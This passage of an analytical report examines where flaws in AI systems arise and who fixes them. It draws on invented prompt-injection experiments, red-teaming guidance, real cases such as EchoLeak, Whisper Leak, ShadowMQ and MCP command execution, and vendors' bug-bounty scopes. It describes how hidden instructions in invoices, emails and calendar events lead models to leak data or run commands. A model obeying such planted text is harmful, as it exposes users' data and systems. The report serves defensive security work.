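Restricting the query function to the logged-in policyholder's record stops the leak without changing the model. Zero leaks in 100 trials would still be consistent with a leak rate of up to 3.7%. The tester can get stronger evidence by calling the function directly and requesting every other policyholder's record. If the function rejects all of these requests, the protection does not depend on the model's behaviour.

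So the model and the application's access rights both contribute to the leak, and the application can stop it. Some danger remains because the model still follows hidden instructions in 40% of trials. If the chatbot can also change records, a dishonest garage could give a customer an invoice with hidden text that makes the chatbot redirect that customer's payout. The new check would allow the change because the customer is logged in and the record is theirs. The insurer would need another control, such as asking the customer to confirm new bank details outside the chat.

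Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, found a similar pattern in an experiment with real effects, such as ledger entries and deleted files. The model proposed the harmful action in about half of 360 attacks. A gate that required a confirmation recorded by the platform blocked all of these actions, and all 20 legitimate tasks still worked. Instructing the model to ignore commands in outside content also stopped every attack, but all 20 legitimate tasks then failed. That result depended on the model's behaviour, whereas the gate worked even when the model attempted the harmful action. Yin built the defences and most of the attacks for this small test, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. The experiment still shows why a tester should count what the model attempts separately from what the system allows.

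### Cause, cheapest remedy and blame

The experiment showed that the leak needed both a model that followed the instructions in the invoice and an application that let the chatbot read everyone's records. That explains what caused the flaw, but not where it is cheapest to stop or who is to blame. The companies behind the chatbot could easily confuse these three questions.

What to fix first depends on how much work each fix takes, as well as on what caused the leak. The software company can probably restrict the query function in a few days. The AI company would have to retrain a model that many other customers use, and retraining would probably make the attack succeed less often without stopping it entirely. It makes sense to start with the application, even though the model contributed to the leak.

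Blame depends on what each company promised, what it knew and what it could reasonably have done. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model will produce arbitrary output when given untrusted input. A software company that ignored such advice has a weak excuse for giving the chatbot access to every record. But the AI company would share the blame if it had advertised its model as immune to hidden instructions. The success rates would be the same in both cases, so a tester can't use them to assign blame.

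According to *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), security advisories on GitHub describe the defect in the code but often omit the route through the system that makes it exploitable. An advisory about the insurer's chatbot might mention only a missing access check. The AI company would not learn that its model had followed the instructions in the invoice in 40 out of 100 trials, and other developers who use the model would not know to check their own access rights.

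### When neither component fails alone

Some flaws appear only when two components interact. In another invented example, the software company's application labels every upload that passes a virus scan "verified document", which is accurate only with regard to viruses. Model A gives extra weight to anything the developer calls verified, which is usually helpful, while Model B gives such labels little weight. The tester tries each model with and without the label, running 100 trials of each of the four combinations.

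| | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Obeys in 2 trials | Obeys in 45 trials |
| Model B | Obeys in 3 trials | Obeys in 4 trials |

Without the label, Model A is about as safe as Model B, and the label does almost no harm with Model B. If the two effects added up, Model A with the label would obey in about 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 trials. It obeys in 45, and the other 42 come from the interaction between the model and the label.

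Changing only the model lowers the rate from 45 to 4, and removing only the application's label lowers it from 45 to 2. Either change stops the flaw, but a tester who tried only one would blame the component they changed and wrongly conclude that the other had nothing to do with it. When two separate changes each remove a flaw, the tester should also run the test with both changes made.

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested coding agents by giving the same model identical project files through two harnesses, Claude Code and Copilot CLI. A harness is the software that runs an agent's loop and tools. Claude Code did better against one attack because it pauses before running a command. Copilot CLI did better against a variant because its standing instructions led the model to flag an untrusted domain. Without the pause, the model still refused in roughly a third of runs, so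 the pause strengthened the model's existing caution.

*ClawSafety* (2026) found that attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 40.0% of the time in one agent framework and 48.6% in another. That 8.6-point gap is smaller than the 15-point gap between Sonnet 4.6 and the next safest model. Hostile emails worked better than poisoned skills in one framework but worse in the other. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), however, reports that the harness, or agent framework, was the dominant influence on robustness for most of the agents it tested. A tester therefore can't assume that either the model or the framework matters more.

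*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* reports that combining two routes of attack raised the success rate against GPT-5.2 from 50.1% to 65.6%. This is limited evidence that the routes interact, because trying two independent routes would also succeed more often than trying one.

### OWASP's four phases and Microsoft's lessons

OWASP's guide to red teaming divides an assessment into four phases, starting with the model and working outwards. Fault localisation usually starts with a flaw in the complete system and works inwards. The two approaches complement each other because OWASP also advises testers to check whether a weakness in the model reappears in the real system.

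| OWASP phase | What testers examine | Matching steps |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Bias, robustness and the defences that come from training | Bare model; model swap |
| Implementation | Guardrails, retrieved data, and controls such as filters and proxies | One tighter application control |
| System | Other components, hosting, supply chain and the links between them | Another network path or serving stack; direct calls to the query function; logs |
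| Runtime | People, other AI agents and business processes | None |

The procedure has no step for the runtime phase because it covers only flaws inside the software. If a claims handler approves a payment after trusting the chatbot's false summary, the tester could swap every component without learning why nobody checked the claim. Observing or interviewing the staff would be more useful.

OWASP also suggests that separating causes lets several teams work at once. If a system reveals personal data, for example, one team can retrain the model while another improves how the system detects such data.

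Several of the eight lessons in Microsoft's account of testing more than 100 products support this approach. The first is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it. Bullwinkel and colleagues start from a possible harm and work backwards to the routes an attacker could take. The second is that simple methods often work as well as attacks calculated from the model's internal numbers, particularly when an attacker combines weaknesses in several components. In one operation, the team used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions, then an indirect prompt injection to generate a script that called them. Running the script extracted private user data, and testing the model alone could not have revealed the whole route.

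The fourth and fifth lessons are about dividing work between software and people. Microsoft's tool PyRIT can send many attacks and score the replies, which makes it practical to estimate how often a failure occurs. But the team relies on human experts to judge replies about medicine and other specialised subjects. The sixth lesson is that harmful content is harder to measure than most security flaws, partly because testers seldom know why a particular prompt worked. The remaining lessons are that red teaming differs from benchmarking, that models add new risks to old ones, and that the work will never be complete.

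Microsoft records the weakness that permits an attack separately from the attack's impact, and can list several weaknesses for one attack. The product team behind the video-processing service fixed the flaw by updating the outdated component and moving it to an isolated environment with no network access. The published case studies are good evidence that flaws occur in every layer, but they usually name a weakness without comparing success rates across layers, so they don't show how much each layer contributed.

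### Automated failure attribution in agents

An agent may take dozens of steps and fail without any error message. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that a bad early decision may have no visible effect until many steps later. Researchers have therefore asked language models to read an agent's log and find the mistake, a task they call automated failure attribution.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of logs from failed runs by systems in which several agents work together. The task is to identify which agent was responsible for the failure and at which step. The paper compared three methods, all of which beat random guessing. Reading the whole log at once was best for finding the responsible agent, while reading it step by step was better for finding the exact step.

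*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same benchmark. The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Correct agent, short logs | Correct step, short logs | Correct agent, long logs | Correct step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
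| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The best models found the exact step in about half of the short logs, but no model did so in more than 39% of the long ones. The percentages for long logs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the researchers tested only 28 long logs. If so, the 95% Wilson interval for the best step score runs from 24% to 58%, which is too wide to rank the models reliably.

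Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of each of seven small open models to recognise the failing step. The classifiers were right for 37% to 48% of the short logs and 18% to 29% of the long ones, and each was right more often than the same model was when asked. The researchers conclude that the models' activations contain more information about the failure than their answers do. The insurer's tester couldn't use this technique on a commercial model whose activations the tester can't access.

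Better accuracy alone would not let an automated reader replace fault localisation, because the task in Who&When is to name an agent and a step, whereas the insurer needs to know which layer to repair. The hidden invoice might cause a bad query at step 4, but naming step 4 doesn't show whether the model, the instructions or the access rights should change. An automated reader can still suggest where to look first, as long as the tester checks the suggestion by experiment.

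Newer research is moving towards such experiments. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe Who&When Pro, a benchmark with 12,326 labels. Its creators replayed agents' runs up to a chosen point and inserted one error, so they knew what caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that neither this benchmark nor similar methods report how closely a replay matches the original run. Inserted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, which can build up over several steps.

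### When the tester cannot isolate the model

A provider can change a hosted model without giving notice or renaming it. The tester should ask for a fixed, dated version if the provider offers one, and rerun the original arrangement at the end. If the full system obeyed in 40 trials on Monday and 15 on Friday, comparisons between the two days are unreliable.

Even an unchanged hosted model may answer the same request differently each time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls produced matching answers. Four pairs are very few, and the hosted service may have ignored the seed. Still, the insurer's tester should expect to compare success rates, because an exact replay may not be possible.

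Filters that the provider runs are harder to deal with, because the tester may be unable to see them or switch them off. In that case, the "bare" model in step 3 includes those filters. The tester should attribute a failed attack to the provider's service as a whole unless the AI company confirms which part stopped it.

Sometimes the tester can reach the model only through the application, because the software company holds the account or the AI company refuses permission. The tester can still tighten application controls, call the query function directly and read the application's logs. These steps may show how to stop the leak, but not how much the model contributes to it. The tester could substitute an openly released model, but the attack's success rate against it wouldn't indicate the rate against the real model.

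The AI company could instead run step 3 itself and report the count. The tester should supply the prompt and the scoring rule, and ask for the full transcripts, because the AI company would benefit from a low count.

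## What do documented cases show about flaws that cross layers?

A real flaw closely resembles the insurer's invented leak. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal confidential data from a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending them an email. Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, and it can read any email or file its user can. The flaw became known as EchoLeak and is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

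### EchoLeak

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's published account. The email contained instructions worded as an ordinary business request. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

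Microsoft had placed several safeguards along this path. A prompt-injection classifier didn't detect the wording. A filter that removes outside links from answers missed one way of writing them. A browser rule blocked images from unknown sites but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch pages from those sites on request. The application had also put a stranger's email and the company's private files into the same prompt. The model contributed to the leak by following the email's instructions, but every safeguard that failed was in the application.

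Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it could fix the flaw for every customer at once, with nothing for them to install. It had begun repairs by April and deployed the full fix in May, about four months after Aim's report. Microsoft said it had no evidence of real attacks. Microsoft and Aim made the flaw public on 11 June.

The repairs that Reddy and Gujral describe are also in the application. Copilot now strips some links and images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from the model in certain contexts. Reddy and Gujral argue that strictly separating outside text from trusted text could have blocked the attack. They suggest putting tags around outside text and instructing the model not to obey it. This is a weaker barrier than they imply, because a model can still obey tagged text, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre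 has warned.

Microsoft had already fixed a similar flaw in Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email led Copilot to search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024, but six months later Aim had an attack that needed no click. The earlier fix had apparently closed one way for data to get out, while the model could still read the inbox and still followed instructions planted in emails. Amazon fixed a leak through links in its assistant Q for Business more bluntly, by no longer displaying links as clickable.

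### Whisper Leak

An attacker can also learn about a conversation without sending the model anything. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that someone who can watch a person's encrypted traffic, such as an internet provider or another user of a café's wifi, can often tell what topic the person is discussing with a chatbot. Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each packet or the time between packets. Unlike the earlier attack by Weiss and others, Whisper Leak recovers only the topic, not the answer, but it also works against some services that send several tokens together.

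McDonald and Bar Or, who both work at Microsoft, chose the legality of money laundering as their sensitive topic. They sent each of 28 models 100 wordings of a question about it, repeating each wording 100 times, and mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the topic from packet sizes and timings, and tested them on 20 wordings the classifiers hadn't seen.

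McDonald and Bar Or's main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, rather than accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A score of 100% means the classifier can find every conversation on the topic without a false alarm. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. McDonald and Bar Or put the figure for those 17 at 98%, but their table has only 13 models at that level. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

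Few people in real traffic would be asking about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one target conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, they calculated that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. This projection is fragile because the published figures are consistent with a test on only about 2,300 unrelated conversations, where one false alarm corresponds to about four in 10,000. At 10% recall, that one false alarm would reduce the projected precision from 100% to about 2%. McDonald and Bar Or recommend a conservative reading, though they expect an attacker with more training data or longer conversations to observe to do better.

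GPT-4o mini scored 98.6% when OpenAI hosted it and 93.4% when Microsoft did. GPT-4.1 mini scored 98.0% with OpenAI and 89.7% with Microsoft. Since the models were nominally the same, the difference probably came from how each company delivered the answers, which is some evidence of where the flaw lies. A tester can check for this kind of difference by moving a model to another serving stack.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act, and several never replied. McDonald and Bar Or don't name the providers in either group, so customers of the remaining companies can't tell from the paper whether their provider refused. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already sending tokens in groups, probably to reduce network traffic rather than for privacy.

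OpenAI and Microsoft now add filler of random length to each piece of a streamed response. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, adopted this fix in March 2024 in response to Weiss's attack, long before the two larger companies did. Filler is only a partial fix, lowering the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9% on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini. Sending five tokens at a time lowered the score on OpenAI's version from 98.2% to 94.8%, although grouping worked much better on most other models. McDonald and Bar Or think filler probably removes the practical risk for now. All 28 of their main scores are from before the companies made these fixes.

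In the insurer's case, a fix by the AI company would protect only its connection to the software company. If the software company's server discarded the filler and passed the words on one at a time, an eavesdropper on the customer's wifi could still measure them. The software company would need to add its own filler or send the answer in larger pieces.

### ShadowMQ

The network layer also includes model-serving programs, or inference servers. In 2024 Oligo Security, a company that sells monitoring software, examined Meta's Llama Stack and found that it accepted messages over the network without checking who had sent them. It then unpacked them with pickle, a Python tool that can run code hidden in the data. Anyone who could reach the server could run their own software on it and perhaps read customers' prompts. Changes to the model's training or the chatbot's design would not have prevented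 this.

Oligo then found almost identical code in the inference servers vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. The affected file in SGLang opens with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo called the pattern ShadowMQ, after ZeroMQ, the messaging library involved. The Hacker News (2025), which covered the findings in November, traces the root cause to Meta's flaw. Oligo has stronger evidence that SGLang and Modular copied code than that the flaw originated at Meta, because the flaw Oligo found first was not necessarily written first.

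Each project had to repair its own copy of the flaw. Meta replaced pickle with a safer format in October 2024. In May 2025 NVIDIA added a check on where messages come from, and vLLM switched its default to a newer engine without the flaw. Modular replaced pickle in June. When Oligo published its report, SGLang's repair was incomplete and Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve had not been repaired. The flaw survived elsewhere in the industry for at least eight months after Meta's fix. Oligo doesn't say when it told each project, so these dates don't show how quickly any one team responded.

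A patch to an inference server has no effect until the operator installs it, so if the insurer's cloud company kept running an old version of vLLM, the insurer's customers would remain exposed after the project had fixed the flaw. The tester would probably miss the flaw, because an attack typed into the chatbot doesn't reach the server's internal messages. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some clearly belonging to inference servers in live use. These connections are not necessarily all vulnerable, since a program can use ZeroMQ without pickle.

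### Behaviour that the vendor calls intended

In early 2026, Anthropic had two disputes over whether it needed to fix anything. One concerned desktop extensions, add-ons that let Claude's desktop application use other software. They run with the user's full privileges. On 9 February, the browser security company LayerX reported that a calendar event containing instructions could make Claude run an attacker's code. The attack only worked if the user had an extension that could run commands and asked Claude in vague terms to deal with their latest events. LayerX counted 50 affected extensions in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*.

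Anthropic declined to fix the flaw because it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. Anthropic argued that users choose which extensions to install and what to let them do. A spokesperson added that the attack only works if the user has deliberately installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts. LayerX argues that calendar text should never reach a program that runs commands unless the user has explicitly agreed at least once, and that Claude had no fixed safeguard to prevent this.

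Both accounts of the facts can be true. A user may have agreed to let an extension run commands without realising that the commands could come from somebody else's calendar entry. Anthropic could ask for confirmation whenever outside text leads to a command, but this would be less convenient, and people who have already turned off other prompts might turn this one off too. LayerX describes the attack as reliable but gives no success rate. It also assigned the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 itself, and such scores can vary a great deal with the scorer. For example, The Hacker News lists both 6.3 and 9.3 for Meta's flaw in ShadowMQ.

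The other dispute concerned the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In the protocol's "stdio" mode, an application starts a connector as a program on the same computer, using a command stored in its settings. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* (15 April 2026) reports that the command runs even if it fails to start a working connector. An outsider who can change the settings can therefore run any command on that computer. OX Security, which sells tools for securing software, estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable. It confirmed the problem by running commands on six live platforms.

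OX had contacted Anthropic on 7 January. As quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report*, Anthropic answered that this was an explicit part of how such connectors work and that the design "does represent a secure default". LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, said the application's author is responsible for checking untrusted input. The makers of Cursor, a code editor, pointed out that the user has to accept any change to the settings.

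The security policy of the Model Context Protocol project explains the reasoning behind such answers. Starting a connector in this mode already lets it run code, so the protocol's software can't protect the application from it. Anyone who wants to isolate the connector has to do so separately. But the policy's summary of this mode covers attacks between an application and a connector. In OX's cases, the attacker is an outsider who gets into the settings through a web page or a prompt injection, and neither program was malicious to begin with.

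OX wants Anthropic to restrict the commands that its official software kits will start, so that every product built on them is protected. OX's own results cast some doubt on this remedy, because one of the products it broke into, Upsonic, already had a list of allowed commands, and OX found a way around it. A restriction in the shared kits would probably still stop the simplest attacks. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that GitHub's installation withstood OX's tests, which shows that a careful developer can use the protocol safely without this change, although many other products failed.

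Anthropic changed its guidance to recommend caution but did not change the code, which left repairs to the makers of individual products. OX lists ten affected products and marks only three, LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT, as patched. SecurityWeek reports more than 10 patched flaws, which may include flaws in products missing from OX's list.

Anthropic has a good argument about blame, because a function for starting programs isn't defective merely because it starts them, and a developer who lets strangers choose the program has made a mistake. Its argument is weaker on which fix would take the least effort, since one change to the shared kits could protect products whose developers never read the guidance, even if they were all at fault.

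### Where the flaws arose and where companies fixed them

| Case | Where the flaw arose | Where the repair was made | Who made it, and how fast | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Model and application | Application | Microsoft, in about four months | A model that may still obey text in an email |
| Whisper Leak | Network | Network | OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft, in two to four months | A weaker signal, and providers that declined or didn't reply |
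| ShadowMQ | Network (inference servers) | Network, separately in each project | Meta, NVIDIA, vLLM and Modular, over eight months | SGLang partly fixed, Sarathi-Serve not fixed, and servers that nobody has updated |
| Desktop extensions | Model and application | Nowhere, when LayerX published | Nobody | The whole path, for users who allow commands without prompts |
| Model Context Protocol | Application: the shared kits according to OX, the products built on them according to Anthropic | Application: individual products | Three of the ten makers on OX's list, by April 2026 | Seven products without a listed patch, and unchanged kits |

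Companies made repairs in four of the five cases. In EchoLeak they repaired only one of the two contributing layers. In Whisper Leak and ShadowMQ they repaired the layer where the flaw arose. In the fourth case, the Model Context Protocol, the cause is disputed. If OX is right, the product makers are compensating for a flaw in somebody else's code, although both belong to the application layer. The flaw's origin and the place of repair therefore differ in one or two of the four cases.

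This fraction is weak evidence about AI flaws in general, because published cases are a selected sample. Aim, Oligo, LayerX and OX are security companies, and a dramatic finding is good publicity for them. Researchers who practise coordinated disclosure usually wait for a repair before they publish, so flaws that somebody could fix are over-represented. Many other flaws never receive an entry in the public catalogue, and Oligo complains that known problems in inference servers persist without one.

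The sample also leans towards flaws in the software around the model. None of the five cases is a jailbreak of a model on its own, like the image-based one that Microsoft's red team found. An application developer can filter jailbreak requests or limit the damage, but only someone who controls the weights can change how the model responds. If more jailbreaks had a public record of the repair, the share of flaws that companies fix somewhere other than their source might look quite different.

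## Which AI flaws do vendors accept as theirs to fix?

Anthropic decided that the calendar attack was outside its threat model only after LayerX had reported it. Vendors settle many of these questions in advance, either in a disclosure policy, which sets out what researchers should report and how, or in bug bounty rules. These documents define scope by type of flaw as well as by system. They don't fully show which flaws a vendor will fix, because a vendor can fix a flaw that it refuses to pay a bounty for.

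### A study of 264 vendors

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They took the companies from nine product categories listed by the market research firm Gartner, including model providers, chatbot platforms and coding assistants. Companies that only put a chatbot on their website didn't qualify, so the sample would exclude the insurer but might include the software company.

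The researchers searched for each company's policy in the contact files that some websites publish for security researchers, on three bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%). Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The researchers split the AI material in those 48 policies into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two of them first labelled the same 100 passages independently, and their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.816 out of a maximum of 1). One researcher then labelled the rest.

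Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 vendors into three profiles.

| Profile | Vendors | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 9 that encourage AI reports and explain what they want, 29 that add AI products or flaws to their existing lists, and 8 that accept AI reports only through a separate, unpaid channel |
| Silent | 115 | Vendors that have a policy or a security contact but don't mention AI |
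| Restrictive | 103 | 96 with no reporting channel and 7 that refuse AI reports |

The label "restrictive" is misleading for the 96 vendors without a reporting channel, which don't invite reports of ordinary flaws either. Vendors whose policies are silent on AI may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, the code editor, has such a policy but has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Another 49 silent vendors use bounty platforms that have added AI categories to their submission forms, although a researcher can't tell whether the vendor will accept such a report. The study found only seven vendors that openly reject AI flaws. The boundaries between the groups are also approximate, since the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse add up to 53, more than the 48 that supposedly mention AI.

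About half of the model providers (48%) mentioned AI flaws, compared with 17% of other vendors. In a case like the invoice leak, the AI company is therefore more likely to have a policy for such reports, but the software company can fix the flaw more easily.

### Which flaws are in scope

The policies mentioned particular AI flaws 140 times, 94 times as in scope and 46 times as out of scope. The table shows some of the categories.

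| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors agree most about accepting flaws that break a familiar security rule, such as a limit on who may read which data. They disagree about harmful output and mostly reject jailbreaks and hallucinations. Many of the counts are small, and the categories overlap. One vendor might classify the invoice leak as prompt injection and another as a data access flaw, so the insurer's tester would do better to start the report with the stranger's record than with the hidden text.

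Payments follow a similar pattern. Piao and colleagues found 33 bug bounty programmes that publish their rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for other flaws of equal severity, nine generally paid more and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most severe traditional flaw.

These priorities differ from what the public complains about. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents involving these vendors in a public database, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news stories, which cover visible harms more than data leaks that companies quietly fix. Even so, fewer vendors accept reports of harmful chatbot answers than reports of leaked passwords.

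### The reasons for exclusion

Vendors often explain why they exclude a flaw, citing its cause, how much harm it does or how much work it would take to deal with.

| Reason | Vendors giving it | What the reason concerns |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrable impact | 8 | Harm |
| Expected behaviour | 7 | Cause |
| Not reproducible | 5 | Cost of checking the report |
| Low risk | 4 | Harm, weighed against the cost of a fix |
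| Not patchable | 2 | Cost of a fix, and partly cause |
| Affects only the user's own session | No count; Google gives it for jailbreaks | Harm |

Skyscanner, a travel search company, excludes some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Calling a behaviour expected is a good reason to exclude it only if the vendor wants the behaviour, not if the vendor merely knows it will occur. For example, a developer wants its chatbot to write a gloomy poem when a user requests one. If the chatbot obeys hidden text in an invoice, the developer should have predicted this but presumably doesn't want it. A researcher can often tell the two cases apart by checking whether the behaviour breaks the vendor's own rules.

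Piao and colleagues took their title from a similar statement by Google, and suggest that such statements amount to admitting that a product can never be fixed, at least not directly. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, where the statement appears, don't support so strong a reading. Google says there that it often shouldn't disable a feature just because people can abuse it, but that the feature needs protections against abuse at scale. Google also makes reports of abuse risks eligible for rewards under the same rules.

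**No demonstrable impact.** Asana, which makes project management software, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact". This is reasonable if the vendor judges impact by what the product can do. Hidden text does little harm in a chatbot that can only read public opening hours, but the same text makes the insurer's chatbot reveal medical claims. Lack of security impact is not a good reason to dismiss safety flaws such as dangerous medical advice. Amazon says such problems may be "about responsible AI usage", which is a reason to send the report to a different team.

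Google (2023) also excluded harm that was already possible with other tools, such as a dangerous answer available online. This test is sensible for a single fact but works less well when a model combines scattered facts into a plan, because the plan may be unpublished even if each fact is public.

Google's first reason for excluding jailbreaks, given in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (late 2024), was that they typically affect only the session of the person who carries them out. Someone who tricks a chatbot into insulting them has harmed nobody else. But a user who obtains instructions for a weapon can use them after closing the chat, and Google accepts that jailbreaks have real negative effects. The reason doesn't apply to the invoice leak, because that attack exposes another customer's record.

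**Meta excludes problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced".** Google's staff say that when an attack fails for them, they can't tell whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works about once in a hundred attempts. A report can solve much of this problem by giving the model version, the full prompt and the number of successes. If the insurer's tester reports 40 successes in 100 trials and the vendor sees none in 20, the difference is very unlikely to be chance, so the two set-ups probably differ. Poor reproducibility is therefore a reason to ask for a better report, but not to exclude a whole class of flaws.

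Some vendors exclude model flaws because they are hard to fix. OpenAI argued that security problems in a model "cannot be fixed directly", and Google suspects that any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks. Both claims are also partly about cause, because they locate the flaw in the trained model. The difficulty argument has limits, since Microsoft stopped the EchoLeak leak by changing the application. It is stronger for jailbreaks, because no filter is likely to stop them all.

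Vendors have good reason not to pay for every jailbreak, because the supply is endless. Google, for example, rewards only the first person to report a flaw, but has trouble deciding whether two jailbreaks are the same. The reports still deserve attention because they can show a vendor where its safeguards are weakest.

**Low risk.** GitHub says it accepts the low risk of some flaws "as a security/usability trade-off". Every vendor has to make such choices, but they are easier to defend when the vendor tells its customers about them, because customers may bear the harm if the vendor has underestimated the risk.

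### The complaint that vendors answer only for the model

Some researchers complain that vendors take no responsibility for anything outside the model. *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, published in Security Boulevard, reports that vendors "almost universally" told the writer's company that the flaws it had found in several AI tools were not their problem. According to the article, the vendors accepted responsibility for the model's security but not for prompt injections, website vulnerabilities, browser security or users' mistakes.

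This is one security company's account of its own findings, and the company benefits when vendors recognise its work. The article names no vendors and doesn't count the reports or quote the replies at length. Vendors' written policies show nearly the opposite pattern. Vendors most readily accept flaws in data access and authorisation, which usually lie outside the model. For example, Anthropic limits its main bounty to its infrastructure and code, and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations.

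The complaint could still be accurate about the flaws that this company reported, which involved browsers and other software around the model. Vendors often refuse flaws that depend on a user's choices or another company's product. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes attacks that need "extensive or unlikely user actions" and flaws in applications that users create. A Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty for participants in a hacking event in early 2026 also excluded insecurely designed agents that users had created. If the insurer had built its chatbot with Microsoft's tools and given it access to every record, Microsoft could fairly have called that the insurer's mistake.

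The Security Boulevard article concedes that the vendors' position "may be technically defensible". The position is strongest when the other company's product would be unsafe with any AI assistant, and weaker when the vendor's own design makes the attack much worse, as LayerX argued about Claude running commands from a calendar entry.

### Changes since August 2025

The study's data end in August 2025, and all four of the vendors discussed below have since changed their programmes or announced new ones.

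**Google.** In October 2025, Google announced a separate reward programme for AI flaws (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). A flaw counts as AI-related if interacting with a generative model is an integral part of it (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*). According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme covers attacks that change a victim's account, leak sensitive data or steal a model's parameters. It excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems. Many attacks on accounts and data begin with a prompt injection, so Google presumably pays for the result and not for the injection alone.

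Google doesn't think a reward programme is "the right format" for harmful content, so it asks people to report it through the feedback tools in each product. Its new programme excludes jailbreaks, although a year earlier Google had planned grants for selected researchers to study them and had said it was reconsidering whether to include them. Google still wants reports of jailbreaks but objects to paying bounties for them.

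In September 2025, Microsoft removed "Model Manipulation" from the list of flaws its Copilot bounty rewards. It still pays for "Inference Manipulation", which means altering a model's answers without changing the model itself. Microsoft rates a prompt injection by its effect on other people. It is "critical" if an attacker can take another user's data without that user doing anything, and "important" if the victim has to click something. The invoice leak would be critical, because the customer whose record appears doesn't have to do anything.

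Microsoft classifies harmful content as in or out of scope for investigation, without a severity rating. The categories include unfair treatment of demographic groups, so researchers can report a biased image generator, but they don't earn a bounty for it. They submit such reports through the same portal as security flaws and mark them "AI derived harm".

Microsoft's Copilot bounty covers third-party and open-source components in the service, and ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that Microsoft has extended this approach to all its products. But Microsoft tells Copilot researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model to OpenAI. Microsoft may be able to patch or replace an open-source library, whereas OpenAI is better placed to retrain its own model. However, customers use Copilot as a Microsoft product, and Microsoft could limit the damage a vulnerable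 model does there.

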